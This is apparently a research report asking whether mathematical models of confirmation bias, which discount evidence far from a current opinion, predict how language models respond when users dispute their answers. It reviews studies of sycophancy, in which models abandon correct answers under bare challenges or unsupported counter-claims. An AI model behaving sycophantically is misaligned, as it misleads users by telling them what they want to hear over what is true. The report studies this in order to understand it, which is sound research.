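# Confirmation-Bias Models and Sycophancy: Does Discounting Distant Evidence Predict How Language Models Respond to Pushback?

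## Confirmation bias, sycophancy and user pushback

Confirmation bias is the tendency to handle evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Sycophancy, as AI researchers use the word, is a language model's tendency to side with its user beyond what the user's reasons justify. The two seem to have opposite effects when a user contradicts a model's opinion, since confirmation bias would lead the model to keep that opinion and sycophancy would lead it to adopt the user's.

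In a hypothetical exchange, a user asks a language model whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The model answers 25.3. The user replies that this is wrong and that the latitude is 16.8. The model can then keep its answer or switch. The question comes from an experiment by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, though there the objection came from a fictitious second model instead of a user. They made each wrong option by adding or subtracting half of the true value, so 16.8 must be correct and the user is right to object.

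Whether the language model keeps its answer or gives way might depend on how sure it was, on the reasons the user gives, or on who the user claims to be. It might also depend on how far 16.8 lies from 25.3. Some mathematical models of confirmation bias in people assume that a person gives a piece of evidence less weight the further it lies from their current opinion. This report calls that discounting by distance. The idea was not developed to describe chatbots, and it is far from obvious whether it does.

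### Confirmation bias

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological literature, describes how people acquire and use evidence one-sidedly, mostly without realizing it. This differs from a lawyer deliberately building a case. The term covers at least three activities, and the differences between them matter here.

People can search for evidence in a biased way. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triplets. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and then proposed only triplets that fit that guess. If the real rule is "any three numbers in increasing order", all of those triplets fit it too, so the tests never show that the guess is wrong. Memory can also be biased. Nickerson cites work by D. Kuhn in which children and young adults tended to recall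 evidence as fitting their theories better than it had.

Biased interpretation, by contrast, concerns how people weigh evidence they already have. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer scrutinising arguments that contradicted their beliefs, worked harder to refute them and judged them weaker. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Almost all the participants returned to their original view, and they found more fault with the study that contradicted it. A later check, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that genuine polarisation occurs but infrequently, although writers often cite the 1979 experiment as proof that mixed evidence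 drives people further apart.

Only biased interpretation is relevant to the latitude exchange. The user gives the model the contrary claim, so the model has nothing to search for, and the whole conversation is in the text the model uses to produce its next reply, so it has nothing to recall. According to Nickerson, people show the bias even towards hypotheses in which they have no stake. An account of the bias therefore does not need a motive, which would be awkward to attribute to a language model.

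*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) defines confirmation bias in language models as a tendency to amplify the framing of the user's prompt. Under this definition, the model favours the user's belief, which is close to sycophancy. This report uses the term in its psychological sense, to mean that the model favours its own earlier answer.

### Pushback and sycophancy

Pushback is a user's message disputing an answer the model has given. It may be a bare challenge, such as "Are you sure?", which offers no alternative, or a counter-claim, in which the user asserts a different answer, with or without reasons. In the latitude exchange, the user makes a counter-claim without giving reasons.

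Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked the company's model, Claude, for advice about their lives. Users disputed what Claude told them in 21% of conversations about relationships and in 15% on average in other domains. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. That gap is a little hard to interpret because the classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude kept its position when challenged, and a model can only fail that check if a user challenges it.

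The form of the pushback makes a large difference. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports from earlier experiments that "Are you sure?" leads chat models to drop a correct answer on 10 to 80% of items, depending on model and wording, and that naming an alternative usually shifts answers more than doubt alone. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of naming an alternative by adding "I think the answer is" and a specific option to an otherwise identical objection. The share of replies matching that option rose by 14 to 50 percentage points, depending on model and task. Part of the rise may occur because a model that abandons its answer after a bare challenge has to choose a replacement unaided, and may choose a different option. A bare challenge also takes no position, so it has no defined distance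 from the model's answer by which to discount it.

Sycophancy is harder to define. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five core ways researchers have measured it, and note that the word ordinarily implies insincerity for personal gain. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces how the term came to be used in AI. In 2021 Cotra wrote of sycophants who do whatever makes you happy in the short term. Perez and colleagues then observed models repeating back a user's preferred answers, and Sharma and colleagues gave what became the common definition, responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. The usual explanation is that training on human approval rewards agreement.

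Some researchers also count praise and a validating tone as sycophancy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) distinguish this social sycophancy from substantive sycophancy, in which the model's judgement shifts. For example, a model can say it understands why a user likes a poem and still call the poem flawed. Isley and colleagues had a language model rewrite people's comments on moral dilemmas in a more receptive style. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher on standard measures of social sycophancy. Tone is therefore a poor guide to whether a position changed, and only a change of position matters for the latitude exchange.

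Papers differ on when a model's change of position counts as sycophantic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) judges the change by whether the user's claim is true. If a user says that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, although it answers 6 under a neutral prompt, the agreement is sycophantic. Agreement with a correct claim is genuine. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge the change by the support available when the model made it. They note that good evidence can point to a wrong answer and that an unsupported assertion can happen to be true. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, count a shift towards a user's cue as sycophantic only if it also leaves the model less grounded in evidence, so a revision in response to new evidence does not qualify.

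This report follows Shapira and colleagues in defining sycophancy as moving towards a user's position by more than the support offered for it warrants. By this definition, a model that drops 25.3 merely because the user insisted may have been sycophantic even though it ended up with the right latitude. A rule about how much weight a claim receives has to exclude the luck of the user happening to be right, which a truth-based definition would count.

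It also follows that a changed answer is not sycophantic in itself. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, put multiple-choice questions to four small open models, replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and counted changes in both directions. The model Qwen3-4B, with up to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) for its reply, abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and repaired 43.2% of its wrong ones. Lee writes the net change in accuracy as

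$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k,$$

where $a$ is the accuracy before the challenge, $c$ the share of wrong answers repaired and $k$ the share of right answers lost. Qwen3-4B began at 66%. Out of 1,000 questions it therefore repaired about 147 answers and lost about 90, a gain of 5.7 percentage points. A count of lost answers alone would have recorded only the damage. With replies capped at 96 tokens the gain vanished, and accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 1.3 points, so the result depends heavily on whether the model has room to work through the question again.

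*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) also reports that models switched more often on questions where they had been uncertain than on questions where they had been certain, by 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points on average across datasets. Some of that switching is desirable in a careful adviser, but uncertainty can't explain all switching. Even with full replies, Lee's Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had assigned at least 90% probability, after a challenge that contained no information about the question.

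### How far a claim should move an opinion

Bayes' rule is the usual standard for judging whether a change in belief is too large or too small. It combines the prior, the probability one gives a hypothesis before hearing the evidence, with the likelihood, the probability of that evidence if a given hypothesis is true. The result is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after hearing the evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), a framework for measuring sycophancy, applies these terms to language models, using "belief" to mean only the probability a model gives when asked.

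The rule is simplest in log-odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Writing $H$ for the hypothesis and $E$ for the evidence,

$$\log\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \log\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} + \log\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}.$$

Updating then only requires addition. The last term is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of one, so it adds zero.

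Suppose the model gives 25.3 a probability of 80%. The odds are 4 to 1, and the log-odds, using natural logarithms, are 1.39. An objector who is right 70% of the time on such questions says 16.8. The objector had a 30% chance of saying this if 25.3 is correct and a 70% chance if 16.8 is correct, so the likelihood ratio is 3/7, and its logarithm is −0.85. Adding this to 1.39 gives 0.54, or a probability of 63%. The model should keep its answer but be less confident in it. If the objector were right 90% of the time, the evidence would add −2.20, the probability of 25.3 would drop to 31%, and the model should switch. Assuming that the two make their mistakes independently, the model should switch when the objector's accuracy exceeds the model's own confidence.

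The fall from 80% to 63% does not change the answer, so recording only whether a model kept or changed its answer misses many shifts in confidence. The calculation also requires the objector's accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues stated it in the prompt, but a user's accuracy is rarely known, so anyone judging whether a model's response was excessive has to decide how reliable the user should have seemed.

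Latitude is a quantity, however, and without the two options the model could settle anywhere between 16.8 and 25.3. The standard way to describe an opinion about a quantity is a normal distribution, or bell curve, which is defined by its mean and variance. The mean is the centre of the curve and the best single guess. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a more confident opinion has a smaller variance. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, is easier to picture, because about two thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. An opinion with mean 25.3 and standard deviation 4 puts about two thirds of its probability between 21.3 and 29.3 degrees.

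When someone with such an opinion receives a report whose errors also follow a normal distribution, Bayes' rule averages the two, weighting each by one divided by its variance. If the variances are equal, the new mean lies halfway between the opinion and the report. A report of 16.8 pulls an opinion of 25.3 down to about 21. A report of 60 would pull it up to nearly 43, which seems absurd, since most people would sooner conclude that the speaker had made a mistake. In this simple calculation, the opinion moves the same fraction of the way toward the report however far apart they are, but discounting by distance makes that fraction depend on the gap. *Mathematical models of confirmation bias* (Baker, 2022) develops models in which people treat some observations as less reliable because of where they lie relative to current opinion. Baker doesn't regard this habit as irrational in itself.

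### Too little movement and too much

In the worked example, the probability of 25.3 should fall from 80% to 63%. A reasoner with confirmation bias would move too little towards the contrary claim, perhaps stopping at 75%, while a sycophantic one would move too much, perhaps dropping to 40% and switching answers. No one can make both errors in response to the same claim, yet language models are criticised for both. Kumaran and colleagues set out to explain why the same models can appear stubbornly overconfident in their first answers and prone to excessive doubt once challenged.

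For one rule to explain both confirmation bias and sycophancy, the same formula with the same settings would have to produce too little movement in some exchanges and too much in others, depending on something measurable before the model replies. Distance between the user's claim and the model's answer is a candidate. Discounting distant claims can only shrink their effect, so it cannot cause excess movement by itself. But a single declining curve could produce both errors if the model trusted users far too much when their claims were close to its own answer and trusted them less as the distance grew. If its answer was 25.3 and a user said the latitude was 24, it would move too far, which would look like sycophancy. If the user said 60, it might hardly move, perhaps less than it should, which would look like confirmation bias.

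Other accounts could explain the same complaints. A model might give users' claims too much weight at every distance, and its apparent stubbornness might have another cause. Kumaran and colleagues propose two separate tendencies, a pull towards consistency with the model's earlier answer and an oversensitivity to contradiction, and neither depends on distance. To distinguish these accounts, an experimenter would have to ask for a number without offering options and vary how far the user's figure is from the model's, keeping the speaker and the stated reasons the same. The experimenter would also have to record how far the model's answer moved, because a count of changed answers would treat a switch from 25.3 to 24 the same as a switch from 25.3 to 60.

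## How discounting by distance produces persistence and polarisation

Someone who moves only half as far as they should in response to each claim could still reach the truth with enough evidence. Baker asks where a person ends up, and how certain they become along the way, if observations keep arriving and they discount all of them by the same rule. The answer depends heavily on the rule, and the one that looks most natural gives the worst results.

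### Updating without bias

In Baker's running example, someone believes that a patient's blood pressure is about 120 (in millimetres of mercury), with a standard deviation of 5. The true mean is 140, and single readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10. Write $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ for the mean and variance of the starting opinion, $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the readings, and $\bar X$ for the average of the first $n$ readings. Bayes' rule then gives a new opinion with variance $v$ and mean $m$:

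$$\frac{1}{v}=\frac{n}{\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2},\qquad m=v\left(\frac{n\bar X}{\sigma^2}+\frac{\mu_0}{\sigma_0^2}\right).$$

The formula for the mean printed in Baker's paper mistakenly divides by $v$ instead of multiplying by it. After four readings that average 140, $v$ is 12.5 and the bracketed term is 10.4. Multiplying them gives 130, whereas dividing would give a blood pressure below 1.

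The starting opinion counts as much as four readings here, because its variance is a quarter of a single reading's. Four readings bring the person halfway, to 130. It takes 36 to reach 138 and 396 to reach 139.8. An unbiased person with a firm opinion can look stubborn for a long time, so slowness alone is weak evidence of bias. In the Baker models that discount one side more than the other, the opinion never settles on the true mean, however many readings arrive.

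### Distrusting high readings

The simplest of these models, the exponential model, describes someone who distrusts high readings. The person treats a reading $X$ as if its variance were $\sigma^2\exp(\beta X/\sigma)$ instead of $\sigma^2$, where $X$ is the distance above the true mean and $\beta$ sets the strength of the bias. Weight is one over variance, so relative to an unbiased observer the reading gets a weight of

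$$w(X)=\exp(-\beta X/\sigma).$$

With $\beta=0.2$, a reading of 150 gets 0.82 times its proper weight and a reading of 130 gets 1.22 times. Baker calls this directional discounting because only observations on one side lose weight. In this version, observations on the other side gain weight.

The limiting bias follows from one line of algebra. Multiplying the bell curve of the readings by the weight gives another bell curve of the same width, with its centre moved:

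$$e^{-X^2/2\sigma^2}\,e^{-\beta X/\sigma}=e^{\beta^2/2}\,e^{-(X+\beta\sigma)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The person's opinion settles where an unbiased observer's would if the readings were centred on $-\beta\sigma$. With $\beta=0.2$ the opinion climbs from 120 and stops at 138. With $\beta=1$ it stops at 130, and with $\beta=-1$, which describes someone who distrusts low readings, it stops at 150.

The person also overestimates how precise the estimate is. An unbiased estimate from $n$ readings has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Baker's biased observer believes the variance is $e^{-\beta^2/2}$ times that, but it is actually $(1+\beta^2)e^{\beta^2}$ times that. For $\beta=1$ the factors are about 0.61 and 5.4. After 100 readings, such a person would put the standard deviation of the estimate at 0.8, but estimates made this way have a standard deviation of 2.3, around a centre that is 10 too low. The overconfidence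 is substantial only when the bias is strong. At $\beta=0.2$ the factors are 0.98 and 1.08.

This rule doesn't depend on what the person currently thinks. Someone who starts at 160 with $\beta=0.2$ also ends at 138, after distrusting the readings that agreed with them. That is a fixed preference for low numbers, and it coincides with confirmation bias only when the person starts out low. Baker acknowledges that this feature is unrealistic.

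### Discounting relative to current opinion

The obvious fix is to measure the discount from the person's own opinion. To do this, Baker scores each candidate value $\lambda$ for the true mean by how badly the readings fit it, discounting readings above $\lambda$. The weight on a reading $X$ becomes $\exp\{-\beta(X-\lambda)/\sigma\}$.

This relative exponential model fails because a candidate far below the readings gets almost no penalty. If the candidate is 40, practically every reading lies far above it and gets almost no weight. With $\beta=1$, the average weighted misfit is about 3.3 for a candidate of 140 and 0.006 for a candidate of 40. The starting opinion slows the estimate's downward drift at first, but its effect fades as readings accumulate, and the estimate keeps falling. The model therefore has no limiting bias, and so no limiting influence function.

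The runaway occurs because the person weighs the whole record again for every candidate. With the same weights, a person who weighs each reading only once, against the opinion held when it arrives, settles at $-\beta\sigma$, the same value as in the simple exponential model. Shifting the reference point multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so the balance between high and low readings does not change.

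Baker's "sweet spot" model removes the direction and keeps the distance. The observer assumes that errors follow a t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal, which makes wild readings less surprising and therefore less informative. The weight falls equally on both sides, in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{1+\beta(X-\lambda)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

An observer who expects occasional gross errors has good reason to use such a rule, and *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) defends biased interpretation more generally as consistent with Bayesian updating. The bias tends to zero as readings accumulate, because readings that are too high and too low lose the same weight and so balance only at the true mean. If someone starts at 120 with a standard deviation of 5 and $\beta=1$, a single reading of 140 moves the peak of their opinion to about 122, compared with 124 under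 the unbiased rule, but further readings still bring it to 140.

Symmetric discounting can make an observer underconfident or overconfident, depending on $\beta$. At $\beta=1$, Baker's formulas give a perceived variance of 1.45 times the unbiased value, compared with a true variance of 1.31 times that value, so the observer is slightly underconfident. At $\beta=4$, the perceived variance is 1.42 times the unbiased value and the true variance is 1.89 times that value, so the observer is overconfident.

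The constant variance model instead discounts readings by direction alone. It multiplies the variance of readings above the current opinion by $\gamma$, however far above they lie, and in the simplest case leaves the variance of readings below unchanged. The opinion settles where the upward pull, divided by $\gamma$, equals the downward pull. With $\gamma=2$, this point is 0.28 standard deviations below the truth, at 137.2.

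In the log-gamma model, named after the lopsided distribution that the observer assumes for the readings, the discount has both direction and distance. The effective weight of a reading at a signed distance $d=X-\lambda$ is

$$\frac{1-\exp(-\beta d/\sigma)}{\beta d/\sigma},$$

which is close to one for readings near the opinion, shrinks for those further above it and grows for those below. The limiting bias is $-\beta\sigma/2$, half that of the exponential model, and the perceived variance equals the unbiased one. The true variance is larger, by a factor of 1.72 at $\beta=1$.

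### The influence function

Where an opinion finally settles is hard to observe, since nobody takes infinitely many readings. A more practical quantity is how far one new observation moves an opinion, as a function of where the observation lies. This curve is the influence function. After many readings any single one moves the average only slightly, so Baker multiplies the movement by $n$ to get a figure that doesn't shrink as evidence accumulates. Writing $I(d)$ for that figure, the unbiased rule gives $I(d)=d$, a straight line. The biased models give

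$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{constant variance:}\quad & I(d)=\begin{cases} d/(\gamma\Phi_-+\Phi_+) & d>0\\ \gamma d/(\gamma\Phi_-+\Phi_+) & d\le 0\end{cases}\\
\text{log-gamma:}\quad & I(d)=(\sigma/\beta)\{1-\exp(-\beta d/\sigma)\}\\
\text{exponential:}\quad & I(d)=d\,\exp(\beta^2/2-\beta d/\sigma)\\
\text{sweet spot:}\quad & I(d)=\frac{d}{c\,(1+\beta d^2/\sigma^2)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\Phi_-$ and $\Phi_+$ are the shares of readings below and above the settled opinion, and $c$ is a constant that depends on $\beta$ and equals 0.344 when $\beta=1$. Baker does not print the sweet-spot curve, but it follows from the paper's general formula. The table shows what these formulas give for the blood-pressure readings, with $\gamma=2$ and $\beta=1$.

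| Model | Opinion settles at | Influence, 10 below opinion | 10 above | 20 above | 40 above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unbiased | 140 | −10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Constant variance | 137.2 | −14.4 | 7.2 | 14.4 | 28.8 |
| Log-gamma | 135 | −17.2 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Exponential | 130 | −44.8 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Sweet spot | 140 | −14.5 | 14.5 | 11.6 | 6.8 |

All four biased rules could loosely be called confirmation bias, but they differ in how much a very distant observation moves the opinion. In the constant variance model, the observation's influence keeps growing in proportion to its distance. Baker calls the curve a straight line, but it is straight only on each side of the opinion, and the slope is twice as steep for observations below it. In the log-gamma model, the influence keeps rising but flattens out below a ceiling of $\sigma/\beta$. In the exponential and sweet-spot models,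 it falls back towards zero, so an observation 40 above the opinion moves it less than one 10 above. Baker finds this paradoxical because the stronger evidence has the smaller effect.

The fall in influence may be hard to observe. In the exponential model, influence peaks $\sigma/\beta$ above the opinion, which is 10 when $\beta=1$ and 50 when $\beta=0.2$. With $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at a reading of 188, nearly five standard deviations above the true mean, so an experimenter who tested a mildly biased person with ordinary readings would see only the rising part of the curve.

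In the sweet-spot row, a reading 10 away has more influence than it would on an unbiased observer (14.5 against 10), because distant readings contribute so little that nearby ones make up most of the effective evidence. Discounting by distance can therefore make someone more responsive to nearby claims relative to the rest of their evidence, even though no claim gets extra weight for being near.

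### Opposite certainties

Suppose the question is whether the true mean lies below some threshold $L$, perhaps the level at which a doctor would prescribe a drug. An observer with estimate $m$ and perceived standard deviation $s$ gives this a probability of

$$P(\text{mean}<L)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{L-m}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The paper prints the difference the other way round.) As readings accumulate, $s$ shrinks towards zero and the probability goes to 0 or 1, depending on which side of $L$ the opinion settles.

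Suppose the threshold is 140 and two observers, one with $\beta=1$ and one with $\beta=-1$, receive the same readings. Their estimates settle at 130 and 150. After 25 readings, each believes the standard deviation of their estimate is about 1.6, so for an observer at the settled value the threshold is more than six standard deviations away. One is practically certain that the mean is below 140, and the other that it is above. This is polarisation in the full sense, because the same evidence has made them surer of opposite conclusions. But their estimates stop moving, and if the threshold were 120, both would conclude that the mean is above it.

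Symmetric discounting by distance can't produce polarisation on its own. Two sweet-spot observers who start at 120 and 160 both end at 140. But if one observer doubles the variance of all readings above their opinion, however far away, and another does the same for readings below, they settle at 137.2 and 142.8. Polarised opinions are therefore poor evidence that people discount by distance, because a bias that depends only on direction also produces them.

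Baker also assumes the direction of the bias. An optimist about sales figures has one sign of $\beta$ and a pessimist has the other, and the model does not explain why. In Rabin and Schrag's (1999) *First Impressions Matter*, the direction instead follows from the person's opinion. A person begins by thinking two hypotheses, A and B, equally likely. Signals then arrive one at a time, each pointing to the true hypothesis with probability $\theta$. Once the person leans towards A, they misread a signal for B as a signal for A with probability $q$, but read signals for A correctly. They do not notice the misreading and otherwise follow Bayes' rule.

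Suppose B is true but the person has come to lean towards A. The next signal will look like support for A if it really points to A, which has probability $1-\theta$, or if it points to B and the person misreads it, which has probability $q\theta$. When these add up to more than one half, that is, when

$$q>1-\frac{1}{2\theta},$$

the false belief tends to strengthen itself. For signals that are right 75% of the time, the threshold is one third. With $q=0.5$, about 13% of people would end up certain of the wrong hypothesis after unlimited evidence. With signals right only 60% of the time, the figure is 34%.

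An error is harder to correct when a person starts out leaning towards it. In one of Rabin and Schrag's calculations, a person begins with 60% confidence in the wrong hypothesis, receives signals that are right 55.1% of the time, and misreads a third of the signals that contradict their current belief. This person has a nearly 80% chance of never escaping the initial error. Two people who lean opposite ways can see the same signals and both become more confident, because each misreads some of the signals that favour the other's view.

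In Rabin and Schrag's model, the chance of misreading a contrary signal doesn't depend on distance. It is the same for someone who barely leans towards A as for someone who is almost certain. Rabin and Schrag call this unrealistic, but expect their qualitative results to hold without it. Misreading also has a stronger effect than discounting, because it turns contrary evidence into support. They say that merely overlooking contrary signals would have the same qualitative effects. However, the person would have to overlook signals more often than they would have to misread them. If the person drops contrary signals with probability $q$ instead of reversing them, a false belief tends to reinforce itself when $q>2-1/\theta$, which is exactly twice the original threshold. If signals are correct 75% of the time, the person would have to overlook more than two thirds of the contrary evidence for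 this to happen.

Nishi and Masuda (2018), in *A collective opinion formation model under Bayesian updating and confirmation bias*, adapted the rule to people who hear only one another. For two people, the same threshold separated eventual agreement from possible lasting disagreement. In simulated groups of 100, $q$ had to be close to zero for every run to end in agreement.

### Persuasion by a distant opinion

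A user who disputes an answer is perhaps less like a thermometer and more like another person with an opinion. Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, built a rule for that case. Both parties spread probability over a set of possibilities. If the listener gives possibility $k$ a probability $p_k$ and the speaker gives it $q_k$, the listener forms an average $a_k$ and from it a new probability $p_k'$:

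$$a_k=(1-\epsilon)\,q_k+\epsilon\,p_k,\qquad p_k'=\frac{\sqrt{a_k\,p_k}}{\sum_j\sqrt{a_j\,p_j}}.$$

The listener first averages the two opinions, keeping a share $\epsilon$ of their own. The listener then multiplies the average by their original opinion and takes the square root, which pulls the result back towards possibilities they already found likely. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

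Allahverdyan and Galstyan chose the rule so that a speaker has no effect on a listener whose opinion either matches the speaker's exactly or doesn't overlap with it at all. For bell-shaped opinions, small disagreements move the listener's best guess by a fixed fraction of the gap, as in ordinary weighted averaging. If $\epsilon$ is above about 0.25, the movement peaks as the gap widens and then declines. Below that, the listener trusts the speaker so much that the listener's best guess keeps following the speaker's as the gap widens, then suddenly drops most of the way back once the gap passes a critical size. The opinion as a whole usually changes most when the speaker's best guess is two to three of the listener's standard deviations away.

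When a speaker's opinion is far from the listener's, the listener's probability distribution still changes, but its peak, the listener's best guess, does not move. Somebody who recorded only the stated opinion would therefore underestimate the effect of a distant speaker.

The condition that agreement has no effect is more debatable. Allahverdyan and Galstyan find it unrealistic that Bayes' rule makes people revise their opinion after hearing it repeated. That seems right when the other person is only repeating what they heard, but when someone reaches the same estimate independently, that is usually a reason to be more confident in it. The condition also makes their rule sharply different from Rabin and Schrag's, in which a supporting signal always counts in full.

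### Whether early evidence counts for more

Accounts of confirmation bias often include a primacy effect, a greater weight on earlier evidence. The usual argument is that the first observation creates an opinion and the opinion then resists the second. Baker models primacy by a separate rule in which a new observation has the perceived variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{v}\right)^{\xi},$$

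where $v$ is the variance of the current opinion and $\xi$ is a positive constant. As the person becomes surer, $v$ falls and each new reading seems less reliable. After many readings,

$$v\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{[(\xi+1)\,n]^{1/(\xi+1)}}.$$

For $\xi=1$, the variance after 50 readings is a tenth of that of a single reading, whereas for an unbiased observer it would be a fiftieth. With $\xi=1$, it takes 5,000 readings to reach a hundredth.

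The discount in this rule depends on how sure the person is, not on where the reading lies. Later readings count for less and less, but the sum of their weights grows without limit, so the opinion eventually reaches the true mean. Primacy in Baker's work is therefore an extra assumption and does not follow from discounting by distance.

In Rabin and Schrag's model, primacy does follow from the bias. At the extreme of $q=1$, the first signal determines which hypothesis the person favours, because the person reads every later signal as agreeing with it.

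Allahverdyan and Galstyan get the opposite result, recency, from a rule they also describe as confirmation bias. Suppose a listener thinks two possibilities are equally likely, with $\epsilon=0.5$. A speaker who is certain of the second possibility moves the listener from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.37, 0.63). Another speaker, certain of the first possibility, then moves them to (0.53, 0.47). The listener ends up closer to whoever spoke last, because the opening speaker also changed the shape of the listener's opinion in a way that made the next speaker more effective. Allahverdyan and Galstyan conclude that the standard argument from confirmation bias to primacy does not hold in general. Their rule can produce primacy if the listener gives less attention to the later speaker, but that explanation differs from the standard one.

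### Ignoring distant opinions altogether

Bounded-confidence models are an extreme case of discounting by distance. A person gives full weight to opinions within a set distance of their own and none to opinions further away. According to Lorenz's *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (2007), Krause and Hegselmann presented the idea in 2000, and a team led by Deffuant did so independently the same year.

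In *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, Hegselmann and Krause simulated 625 people with random starting opinions between 0 and 1. In each round, every person moved to the average of all opinions within a threshold distance of their own, including their own. A threshold of 0.01 left 38 separate opinions, 0.15 left two camps, and 0.25 led to consensus. The two camps form because people with the most extreme opinions have neighbours on one side only, so they move inwards and bunch together. People in the middle move towards these bunches until a gap wider than the threshold opens, after which the two camps no longer influence each other.

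A symmetric rule can therefore keep people apart permanently. This seems to contradict Baker's sweet-spot result, but the results differ mainly because the evidence differs. In Hegselmann and Krause's model, people respond only to one another's opinions, and eventually nobody holds an opinion between the camps. Suppose instead that a lone observer of Baker's blood-pressure readings starts at 120, when the true mean is 140, and ignores any reading more than 5 away. The observer still accepts a few readings between 115 and 125, and more of these are above 120 than below it because the true mean is higher. The observer's opinion therefore rises slowly until it reaches 140. It would stay at 120 only if no readings fell in the accepted range, for instance if they all lay between 135 and 145.

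It also matters that the weight drops to exactly zero. *A Formal Model for Polarization under Confirmation Bias in Social Networks* (Alvim, Amorim and colleagues, 2021) sets the weight to one minus the distance between two opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. It proves that polarisation eventually vanishes if everyone influences everyone else, directly or through others, unless all the members start at one extreme or the other, which makes the weight between the two camps zero. *Consensus in Models for Opinion Dynamics with Generalized-Bias* (Paz, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) extends the proof to a much wider family of continuous weights that stay positive whenever two people disagree, so a connected group reaches consensus however heavy the discount.

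People's opinions can also stay apart without a cut-off if they keep giving weight to their starting opinions. *On Inference of Network Topology and Confirmation Bias in Cyber-Social Networks* (Mao and Akyol, 2019) uses a weight that falls linearly with a person's distance from an information source, and assigns the weight withheld from the source to the person's starting opinion. Two people with different starting opinions can then hear the same source forever without converging. The discount widens the gap between them, but the gap is permanent because they keep giving weight to their starting opinions.

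Bounded confidence can pull moderate people outwards into a camp, but averaging never takes anyone beyond the most extreme opinions present at the start. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of such models by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), classifies bounded confidence under fragmentation and biased assimilation, the one-sided weighing of evidence, under polarisation. An asymmetric confidence interval adds a directional bias. When Hegselmann and Krause let everyone trust opinions further to the right than to the left, the eventual consensus moved right, much as Baker's observers settle to one side of the truth.

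### Five predictions

These models mostly describe long runs of evidence, whereas a user who disputes an answer may do so only once. The following rule illustrates how someone might respond to a single claim, but it is invented, does not come from the papers above and has not been fitted to data. Suppose a person who hears a claim at distance $d$ from their own estimate closes a fraction $0.5\,e^{-d/20}$ of the gap. Someone who believes 120 and hears 130, 140, 160 or 200 then moves by about 3.0, 3.7, 2.7 or 0.7, which is 30%, 18%, 7% or 1% of the gap. An experimenter who tested only 130 and 160 would find nearly equal shifts and might conclude that distance hardly matters, although the share of the gap closed fell from 30% to 7%.

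The models yield five predictions, and no single model yields all of them.

1. **The share of the gap closed falls with distance.** This is discounting by distance itself, and it holds in the sweet-spot model and, for readings on the distrusted side, in the exponential and log-gamma models. A constant share at every distance would fit the unbiased rule or a purely one-sided bias.

2. **The shift flattens or falls at long range.** The log-gamma model implies a plateau, while the exponential and sweet-spot models and Allahverdyan and Galstyan's rule (unless the listener is highly trusting) imply a peak followed by a decline. Detecting either requires claims well beyond the range of ordinary disagreement.

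3. **Contrary evidence counts for less than supporting evidence.** This needs direction. A fair test compares evidence of equal strength at equal distances, because supporting claims tend to lie closer to an opinion and a symmetric discount would favour them anyway.

4. **Early evidence counts for more than late evidence.** Baker's primacy rule and Rabin and Schrag's misreading imply it, and Allahverdyan and Galstyan's rule implies the opposite. Either result could therefore fit some model of confirmation bias, which makes the order of evidence a weak test of discounting by distance.

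5. **Different starting opinions stay apart under the same evidence.** Sufficiently strong misreading can cause this, as can a hard cut-off when no evidence falls in between. Baker's exponential model predicts it only for people with different biases, since two people with the same $\beta$ end up together wherever they began. A test has to run long enough to tell a lasting gap from the slow approach of two unbiased people with firm opinions.

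## When discounting a distant claim is reasonable, and whether people do it

People who move a smaller fraction of the way toward a claim when it is further from their own estimate are not necessarily biased. If they are unsure whether the speaker knows anything about the subject, a number far from anything they thought likely is a reason to suspect that the speaker doesn't, and under Bayes' rule they should discount it.

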